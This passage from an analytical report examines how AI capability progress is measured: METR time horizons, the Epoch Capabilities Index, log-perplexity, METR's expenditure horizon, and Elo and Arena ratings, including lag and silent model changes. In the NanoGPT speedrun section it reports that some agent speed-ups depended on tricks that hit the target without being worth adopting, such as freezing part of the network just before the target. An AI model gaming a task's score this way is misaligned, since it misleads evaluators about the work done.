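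Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimization problems. METR therefore considers the scores legitimate and suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. If so, the 40% figure reflects imprecision rather than bias.

Other errors make horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human times, so a task that defeated several people can get the same length as one that everybody finished. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which is about as large as the downward corrections in METR's post. ErnestScribbler also identified a possible bias that couldn't be tested without more data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those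 tasks would be too short, and growth would look slower than it was.

METR thinks the times it records for humans generally overstate how long an expert would take in their usual work, because the people it hires have little background knowledge of the project. If the overstatement is proportionally the same for short and long tasks, it raises every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time.

The METR employee's post cites evidence from outside the suite that the suite underestimates what AI agents can do. Agents had written a browser and a C compiler, which the employee estimates would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a naive interpretation of the agents' time horizons would have suggested. However, the projects were very precisely specified, and a few impressive successes don't establish a 50% success rate on tasks of that length.

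On balance, the biases probably push the highest 50% time horizons upwards, though failed human attempts make this less certain. The imprecision matters more than the biases. At version 1.1's post-2023 growth rate, a 35% reduction equals less than three months of progress, while the width of Opus 4.6's interval equals 16 months.

Growth rates are more reliable than single readings when the tasks stay the same. In every variation ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But the change from version 1.0 to 1.1 shortened the post-2023 doubling time by about a fifth, and METR regards task selection as the main source of uncertainty. Its analysis shows no sign that the method systematically underestimates rapid progress near the suite's upper limit. If the upward biases grow as models approach that limit, the chart could show an acceleration that didn't happen.

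### How hard is a longer task?

METR's formula relies on a further assumption, that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A tenfold increase in task length should then always be the same step, whether from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with data on 26 models and all 228 tasks. Their simpler version of the formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β*f*(log *t*)

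where α is the model's ability and *f* is a spline, a flexible smooth curve that converts human time into difficulty. All models share the same β and *f*. In METR's formula, *f* is a straight line. Here its shape comes from the data, with the restriction that it can't fall as tasks get longer. A second version uses item response theory to estimate each task's own difficulty. It allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, tasks from the same family to resemble each other, and repeated attempts at a task to be correlated.

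The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of those lengths were about equally hard for AI, though they took humans very different amounts of time. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes differed only slightly in their probability of success on tasks of any length.

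To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both versions did better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the difference was inconclusive for most individual models. All the fitted curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so the reanalysis gives no reason to change the reading for a model like Opus 4.6.

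If models' abilities improved steadily, their true time horizons would rise sharply as they crossed the 2-to-30-minute band in the earlier part of the chart, then rise more slowly again. An analyst who measured progress by human time could mistake these changes in speed for two breakpoints.

METR's published trend largely avoids this problem, perhaps by accident. After rescaling, the ability estimates (α) from the second version matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's straight line seems to have produced a good measure of ability, which METR then labelled in hours and minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

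### Adding longer tasks

In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR wrote that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, and that it needed to build much longer ones. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the suite needed tasks of 16 hours to five days, and asks why METR had added so few since 2025.

Long tasks are scarce partly because timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The usual four attempts would cost at least $32,000, and some would probably fail. Lee expects recruitment to be even harder, since many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend weeks on a test. METR can instead use experts' estimates of how long a task would take, but those are less accurate.

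METR did not update its chart while it lacked suitable tasks. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian described the series as ending with Claude Mythos in May. METR's next update came on 20 November, 196 days after the May notice. If horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they would have grown by a factor of 2.8 in that time. This is a clear case of lag caused by missing measurements rather than by measurements that were too low.

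The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks as well as the longer ones. Newsroom America reports that they found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The same article gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, which is close to version 1.1's 131 days for the period since 2023. The 2025 paper's figure of seven months covered the period since 2019.

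Adding longer tasks lets a suite measure longer time horizons, but each extension has to establish again how human time relates to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the nearly straight line between the two to continue beyond 30 hours. If the line flattens, a small gain in ability will produce a huge jump in the time horizon. If it steepens, time horizons will grow slowly and understate how much models are improving. The relationship may also be weaker for other kinds of work. Human time predicted AI success poorly when METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, and another team got a similar result for a broad range of economically useful tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time whenever a suite grows, because checks that assume a straight line won't reveal a bend.

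## Combined capability indexes and measures with no maximum

METR extends the range of its chart by commissioning longer tasks, which is slow and expensive. Combining existing benchmarks is a cheaper way to cover a wide range of capability, because harder benchmarks can still distinguish models after easier ones saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a combined scale developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and the Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of its method. Other proposed measures have no maximum score. One is how well a model predicts text, and another is how much it can improve a program on a fixed budget.

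### How benchmarks join up

The method applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *D* is the difficulty of a benchmark and α is its slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the scale depends on models tested on several benchmarks. They left out any model with three scores or fewer.

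Models with scores on both an old and a new benchmark link the new one to the existing scale. Suppose the old benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, models X and Y have scores on both benchmarks, and model Z has a score only on the new one.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73.1% | 11.9% | 1 |
| Y | 88.1% | 26.9% | 2 |
| Z | – | 88.1% | 5 |

The old benchmark puts X and Y at levels 1 and 2. Their scores on the new benchmark correspond to log-odds of −2 and −1, so that benchmark has slope 1 and difficulty 3. Z's score on the new benchmark corresponds to log-odds of 2, which puts Z at level 5. On the old benchmark, Z would have scored about 99.3%. Its three-level lead over Y would have been 11 points there, less than the 15 points between X and Y, which are only one level apart.

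The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. On their scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The frontier of released models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit didn't use release dates or training compute, so the method didn't force the trend to be straight.

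### A model that tops every benchmark

Combining benchmarks removes the compression of individual scores only if at least one benchmark is still hard enough for the newest models. Suppose three benchmarks have slope 1 and difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. The best existing model is at level 4 and scores 95.3%, 88.1% and 73.1%. A new model scores 100% on all three. Its higher scores are evidence that it is better, but no finite level fits them best. Similarly, METR's formula gives no finite time horizon for a model that passes every task.

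Regularization keeps the estimates finite by penalizing large values. The table shows the levels that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty of λ*C*², with the benchmarks' difficulties held fixed.

| Penalty weight (λ) | Best existing model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| None | 4.0 | No finite level |

The measured gain is 0.8 units with the strongest penalty and 2.7 with the weakest. The new model would get the same level whether its true capability was 7 or 70. Ho and colleagues also penalized squared values, but their fit adjusts the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes at the same time, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

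Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says its advantages are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the method initially treats all capability levels within a very wide range as equally likely, so it no longer pulls estimates for strong models towards zero.

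However, the new formula can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. A perfect score then implies a finite capability level, because an extremely capable model should score above 99.9%. If a benchmark's noise setting is 0.1, the level that best fits one perfect score is 4.4 log-odds units above the benchmark's difficulty. Moving the cut-off to 99.99% raises that to 4.9. This adds about 6 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and about 2 on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. Tim H (2026) pointed out the problem in November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

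A model with perfect scores on everything wouldn't get an ECI, since Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This rule prevents a meaningless number, but it also means that a model that made a very large leap would at first have no ECI. A smaller leap could leave a model with exactly four scores in that range, and its ECI would then depend heavily on those four.

Evaluators can determine the new model's level only with a harder benchmark. Suppose they add one with 200 questions and a slope of 1. The new model gets half of them right, and the older model at level 4 gets four right, or 2%. This puts the new model at level 7.9. If the older model had got two or six right instead, the estimate would be 8.6 or 7.5. The slope affects the estimate even more. If it were 2, the new model would be at 5.9. Scores near zero provide little information about the slope, so the estimate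 stays uncertain until more models score in the middle of the range.

### New benchmarks and mixed skills

Ho and colleagues suspect that their scale overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models' scores on them lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The first model to do well on such a benchmark could then be rated too high until results from other models correct the difficulty estimate. A shortage of hard benchmarks can therefore cause errors in either direction.

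Faulty questions still lower the estimates for the strongest models, because the basic formula assumes that a perfect score is possible. Other benchmarks in the index reduce this error but don't remove it.

The index also reduces many skills to one number, which works fairly well for most benchmarks. The formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests visual understanding. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

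The same problem affects comparisons at the frontier. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to them. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these scores for released models:

| Model | General ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |
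| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | – |

Astra is ahead by 2 points overall but behind by 3 in software engineering. Someone concerned about AI speeding up software development would learn little from the overall ranking. A sharp gain in one skill can also raise the general index only modestly, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get low scores.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 on 23 October, level with Gemini 4 Argon and behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which tied for first. That score is 2 points higher than the one in Jaeho Lee's comparison. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if it hasn't been retested. Small differences between leading models are therefore weak evidence about the pace of progress. Changes over longer periods are much larger, since 0.55 units a year on the original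 scale is equivalent to about 13 ECI points a year.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. The original method weights each benchmark's average score equally, however many questions the benchmark has. If Epoch AI split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would count roughly twice as much, even though the underlying results would be the same.

### Straight lines and exponential curves

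The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. These trends are mostly the same result in different units. The logarithm of the time horizon plays the same role in METR's formula as *C* does in the benchmark-joining formula, but METR publishes the horizon itself, so equal steps in the logarithm appear as equal multiples of the horizon.

Ho and colleagues checked the connection on models that had both measurements. They fitted a conversion to about 60% of them and used the rest for validation:

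time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The two measures were closely related, with an *R*² of 0.85. For GPT-5, the conversion gives about 3 hours, which is between METR's original and revised estimates. The table converts equal gains in *C* into human working time.

| Capability (*C*) | Time horizon | Increase from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.6 minutes | – |
| 2.0 | 16 minutes | 14 minutes |
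| 2.5 | 1.7 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 3.0 | 11 hours | 9 hours |
| 3.5 | 69 hours | 58 hours |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the models in the original data. Each half-unit increase multiplies the time horizon by 6.3 and, at 0.55 units a year, takes about 11 months. The time horizon would therefore double about every four months, which is close to METR's figure for models released since 2023.

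A straight ECI line and an exponential time-horizon curve therefore both indicate a steady pace of progress, which could be fast or slow. A change of pace would appear as a bend in the ECI line or a change in the time horizon's doubling time. If the pace in *C* doubled, for example, the ECI line would become twice as steep and the time horizon would double in two months instead of four.

The choice of scale also affects how large an evaluation's error appears. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, an index reading that is always 5 points too low converts to about half the true horizon. The error in hours then grows as models improve, even though the error in ECI points stays the same.

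None of this establishes which scale measures improvement in the right units. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this equivalence depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. With the logistic curve, raising a benchmark score from 50% to 73.1% takes the same improvement as raising it from 88.1% to 95.3%. With a curve based on the normal distribution, which test designers also use, the second rise takes a fifth less improvement than the first. Hours have a clearer practical meaning, but a task that takes ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard. The claim that progress is fast is more precise when stated in units such as months per doubling.

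### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure that doesn't depend on writing harder tasks in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pre-training, a language model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token in a text. Log-perplexity measures how well it does this on text that wasn't in its training data:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

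Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%.

The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. Pachocki links the readings to the abilities that appeared at each stage.

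| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model or abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, with fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, with productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, which Pachocki expects but can't specify |

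The test's advantage is that it can rank both GPT-3.5 and models from 2026. A developer can also use it as soon as pre-training ends, without waiting for suitable tasks, so it could reveal some kinds of progress before ordinary evaluations do. OpenAI's graph shows a steep improvement in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term investments in research and compute.

But improvement does have a limit, because no model can predict text perfectly. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the error can go, and that small reductions near this floor may reflect large gains in intelligence. On the graph, a fall from 0.91 to 0.80 looks larger than one from 0.76 to 0.69. If the floor were zero, the first fall would also remove more of the avoidable error, 12% compared with 9%. But if the floor were 0.6, the second would remove more, 44% compared with 35%.

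A more serious objection is that log-perplexity covers only pre-training. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Over that period, METR's time horizon grew from a few minutes to about six hours, largely because developers had learned to train models to reason before answering. Pachocki lists this weakness. He treats later training as bringing out abilities that pre-training has created. That is a reasonable division, but it means the measure can miss years of progress in what people can do with a model.

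Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also distort comparisons of log-perplexity. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 250 (the sum of −ln *p*ᵢ). If one tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 313, the models' log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file would avoid this error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. Unless it corrected for the change, larger tokens could have raised later models' log-perplexities and hidden some of their progress.

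PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks different labs' scores are not directly comparable. Microsoft did get a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model by using OpenAI's test text and the same tokenizer. Developers can therefore compare models if they share the materials, but OpenAI's test text is private. There is also little held-out text, so slight differences are less certain. In response to the general concern, Pachocki argues that labs could find transferable comparisons if they agreed to be transparent.

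Even a precise measurement of perplexity would be hard to interpret. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS, and Pachocki agrees that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. He also says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) challenged the view that benchmark performance is unpredictable. They found that, for a fixed ratio of training tokens to model size, a simple power law linked training budget directly to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests. Their result doesn't identify which abilities a model would have at a log-perplexity of 0.69.

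### How much improvement money can buy

METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon in July to measure how well AI agents can improve something, such as a training algorithm. It is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. If an agent gets quick results at first but then runs out of ideas, its improvement rises steeply with spending, then flattens, and the human eventually overtakes it.

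Unlike the time horizon, this measure counts partial progress and includes the costs of AI use, computing for experiments, and human labor. It also has no maximum score, since there is usually a way to make a program more efficient.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in 82 steps. Two leading contributors told METR that six of their improvements, worth 9.8% in total, had taken about 140 hours. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates of the work other improvements required, and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

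Six models then worked alone from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR repeatedly retested the solutions and found that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two highest horizons depended heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

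| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost of each 1% improvement changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. If that cost is $2,500, Opus 4.8 stays ahead until it has improved the program by about 1.3%, which would cost a human $3,300. If it is $1,000, the human catches up after spending only $120, before Opus 4.8 has found its main improvements. The horizon in dollars is therefore much less certain than the finding that Opus 4.8 sped up the program by between 1% and 1.5%.

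METR left out much of the background research and thinking behind the contestants' ideas, so it probably underestimated the human cost, which would make the published horizons too short. The starting program also contained some AI-generated improvements, which left fewer easy gains for the agents. However, the contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. Some of the rest depended on tricks such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target. Counting only the changes worth adopting would reduce the two horizons to roughly $2,000 and $1,200, if the agents' curves are flat in that range.

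The tested agents made modest contributions to one well-defined problem, but these results don't measure how much agents help when they work alongside researchers, or how they perform on research with no clear score. The results also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted that METR hadn't tested the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

The expenditure horizon's dollar scale has no maximum, but the horizon would be undefined if agents improved enough. If an agent kept making progress as cheaply as a human at every budget, the two curves would never cross. METR suggests that evaluators could then report how much each 1% improvement costs with an agent, as they already do for people.

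## Running ratings that update in limited steps

Most AI benchmarks score each new model independently of its predecessor. A running rating, however, starts from its previous value and moves a limited distance towards each new result, so it can fall behind even when every result is accurate. Chess ratings work this way, and so did Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, in its first months. Smoothing a series of frontier scores to see the trend creates the same problem.

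### How far a running average falls behind

The simplest running rating is the exponentially weighted average:

estimate ← estimate + *a*(new result − estimate)

The constant *a* is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.2, each new result moves the estimate a fifth of the way toward that result.

Suppose capability grows by *r* between results and the results contain no error. If the estimate is *g* behind after one update, it is *g* + *r* behind by the time the next result arrives, and the update reduces that to (1 − *a*)(*g* + *r*). The gap stops changing when *g* = (1 − *a*)(*g* + *r*), which gives

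lag = *r*(1 − *a*)/*a*

With *a* = 0.2, the lag is 4*r*, or four observations' growth. The estimate rises at the right speed but stays that far behind.

If capability instead jumps by *J* and then stays constant, the remaining gap after *n* results is *J*(1 − *a*)ⁿ. With *a* = 0.2, the gap is 80% of the jump after one result, 64% after two and 51% after three. Closing 90% of the gap takes eleven results.

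Ratings reflect an acceleration immediately but understate it at first. If true growth rises from 10 to 15 points per result, the next three measured gains are 11, 11.8 and 12.4 points. The gains then approach 15 as the lag grows from 40 points to 60.

The lag in months is (1 − *a*)/*a* times the interval between results, regardless of the pace of progress. If frontier models are released two months apart, an average with *a* = 0.2 runs eight months behind, or roughly 9 points at the ECI's usual rate of growth.

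### A limit on each step

Some estimators also cap the size of each update so that one unusual result can't move the estimate far. If capability grows by *r* per result and the cap *c* is smaller than *r*, the gap between the estimate and capability widens by *r* − *c* with each result, without limit.

A cap of 10 points would produce the growing shortfall in the table at the start of the report, where capability growth rises from 10 to 15 points a quarter but the measured level keeps rising by 10. Once growth exceeds the cap, the reported growth rate equals the cap. This is the clearest case of systematic underestimation, because accurate new results can't correct it while progress stays fast.

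The cap also makes the estimate too high when performance falls. If capability drops by 15 points a quarter, the estimate drops by only 10, so the excess grows by 5 points each quarter. A capped estimate can also overstate growth after a slowdown. If it is 23 points too low when growth slows to 6 points a quarter, it still rises by 10 points in each of the next five quarters as it catches up.

### Elo ratings

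Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess. After each game, a player's rating *R* changes by

*K*(*S* − *E*)

*S* is the result, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. *E* is the expected result, 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − *R*)/400)). The constant *K* caps the change, since *S* − *E* can't exceed 1. Beating an equally rated opponent adds *K*/2, so a player who always meets such opponents can't gain more than that per game. If the player's ability grows faster, the gap between ability and rating widens without limit.

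Suppose a player rated 1200 suddenly improves to a true level of 1400 and keeps playing opponents correctly rated at 1200. The player now wins 76% of games, while the formula predicts 50%. With *K* = 32, the first game adds 32 × 0.26, or 8.3 points, on average. The gains shrink as the rating rises.

| Games after the jump | Average rating | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1200 | 200 |
| 1 | 1208 | 192 |
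| 5 | 1238 | 162 |
| 10 | 1268 | 132 |
| 17 | 1300 | 100 |
| 61 | 1380 | 20 |

Even a player who won every game would need at least seven to gain 200 points.

For small gaps, Elo behaves much like an exponentially weighted average. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) gives its time constant as 4*s*/*K* games, the number it takes to close about 63% of a gap. The scale *s* is about 174 in ordinary Elo points. After the rating settles, random wins and losses still give it a variance of about *sK*/2.

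| *K* | Time constant | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 games | 19 points |
| 16 | 43 games | 37 points |
| 32 | 22 games | 53 points |
| 64 | 11 games | 75 points |

Doubling *K* halves the lag but raises the random error by about 40%. Szczecinski checked the variance formula by simulating 30 players. The formula predicted typical errors of 42 points for an average *K* of 20 and 72 points for a *K* of 60, and the errors in the simulations were 42 and 76 points.

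Elo's lag matters most when games are rare. Szczecinski found that after six years of results, FIFA's ranking of men's football teams still hadn't settled for the vast majority of countries. An AI model on a popular website can play more games in a day than a national team plays in decades. At 1,000 votes a day, even a *K* of 4 would give a time constant of about four hours, so random error would be a bigger problem than lag.

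### Why Arena pools its votes

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* reports that recalculating the site's early Elo ratings with the matches in reverse order changed them substantially. The order should not matter for models that never change.

The operators of LMSYS's Chatbot Arena first tried to tune *K*, then averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes collected, *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model. This model calculates the probability of a win with the same formula as Elo, but it finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable, counting old and new votes equally. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*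 (2019) relates the two methods by showing that each Elo update is a small step towards the ratings that best fit the results, under a model that assumes constant ability.

Arena justified the change by noting that it has the full history of votes and that most AI models are static. The two methods gave very similar average ratings, but the new confidence intervals better reflected how many votes each model had.

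For an unchanged model, old rating values cause no lag in the Bradley–Terry fit. A new release is rated separately on its own votes, but it must first collect enough of them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets the minimum at 1,000. If the opponents are as strong as the new model and their ratings are exact, 1,000 decisive votes give a 95% margin of about 22 points either way.

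The assumption of a fixed model fails if a provider changes the model but keeps its name. Suppose a model has 8,000 votes against equally strong opponents and then improves by 100 points.

| Votes after the improvement | Rise in the pooled rating | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 19 | 81 |
| 8,000 | 49 | 51 |
| 32,000 | 79 | 21 |

After a model improves, its pooled rating reflects only part of the improvement, roughly equal to the fraction of all votes cast since then. An Elo rating with *K* = 32 would reflect half of the improvement within 20 games. If the model kept improving steadily and votes arrived at an even rate, the pooled rating would lag by about half of the total improvement since the first vote, and the lag would keep growing. If the model got worse, the pooled rating would be too high for the same reason.

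Arena had this problem with GPT-4 because it had combined votes for the March and June 2023 versions under one name. When it separated them, the March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. That difference implies that the older version would win about 57% of decisive votes between them, so the combined rating had probably been too high for the version then in use. Arena considered other explanations, including changes in users' prompts and the lack of matches between the March version and newer models. It then brought the March version back, and the model still did well in its first 1,000 new votes.

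The leaderboard now relies heavily on version names. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in March 2026 Arena added a date to an older image model's name so that the plain name could refer to the latest version. In July, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason. Discarding old votes stops them from influencing a rating, but having fewer votes widens the margin of error.

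Arena's ranking software, which LMArena published, also weights votes to treat models with fewer matches fairly. This corrects for how often models appear, but not for old votes cast on an earlier version of a model.

### Models that change under the same name

The best-known early evidence of such changes is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. Developers saw a separate label for each version, but ChatGPT users saw only the product's name.

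Developers can also choose a model name that doesn't refer to a fixed version. Willison (2025) warned against building software on OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest because the model behind it tended to change without warning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a more recent case in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 under one such name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

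A hosted model can change even when its name is supposed to identify a fixed version. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a hosted model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the next token. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the researchers compared successive sets of 24 readings and flagged only shifts far larger than usual.

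The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that hosts such a model can change how it runs even if the weights stay fixed. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the hosting companies they contacted declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

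These results show that outputs changed, but not whether capability rose or fell. One flagged change was probably a superficial difference in how the system converted tokens to text. The method also requires token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, provided. However, hourly checks cost only about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly running 100 questions from MMLU.

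*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several things that can alter a deployed model, including further training, changes to its standing instructions and quantization, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. A product can also change while its underlying model stays the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes three changes that made the coding tool Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. One reduced the default amount of reasoning, another accidentally deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and the third limited the length of its replies. Anthropic said developers who used its models directly weren't affected. A benchmark run directly on the model would therefore not have shown the decline in Claude Code.

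User complaints alerted people to that problem, but complaints can also increase when a model hasn't changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of fixed models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among repeat voters, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation.

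Rising standards can hide almost all progress. Chen and colleagues estimated that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of roughly 220 Elo points. But the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so anyone judging progress by that share would have concluded that models weren't improving.

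Votes on which answer was better were much more stable than absolute ratings. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes on the same pair showed no trend, which supports Arena's use of comparisons. To correct absolute ratings, Chen and colleagues suggest measuring how much the ratings of other unchanged models shifted in the same month and subtracting that shift. In their data, this reduced the average drift from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

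### The price of faster updates

The simplest way to reduce lag is to take larger steps. Suppose capability grows by 2 points per result and each result has a typical random error of 10 points. An exponentially weighted average then has a random error of 10√(*a*/(2 − *a*)).

| *a* | Lag | Random error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.0 | 2.3 | 18.1 |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
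| 0.6 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The last row uses only the latest result, like a benchmark that tests each release separately. This removes the lag but leaves all the noise of a single measurement. The best setting here is about 0.4, and it would be higher if capability grew faster.

Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller (2024), in *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model*, found the same trade-off in the records of 919 young chess players. The players' official ratings used an average of about 12 games a month, and the researchers tried to reproduce them from far fewer. With one game from each month a player was active, the best *K* was about 139 points. With one game from every second active month, ability changed more between games and the best *K* was about 226.

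That is an increase by a factor of 1.6 for roughly twice as much change between games. *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2026) derives a theoretical upper bound on Elo's error that is lowest when the step grows with the square root of the rate at which abilities change. This suggests a slightly smaller increase, by a factor of 1.4.

### Adding a trend

Holt's method removes the lag under steady growth by estimating the growth rate as well as the level:

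forecast = level + trend

level ← forecast + *a*(new result − forecast)

trend ← trend + *ab*(new result − forecast)

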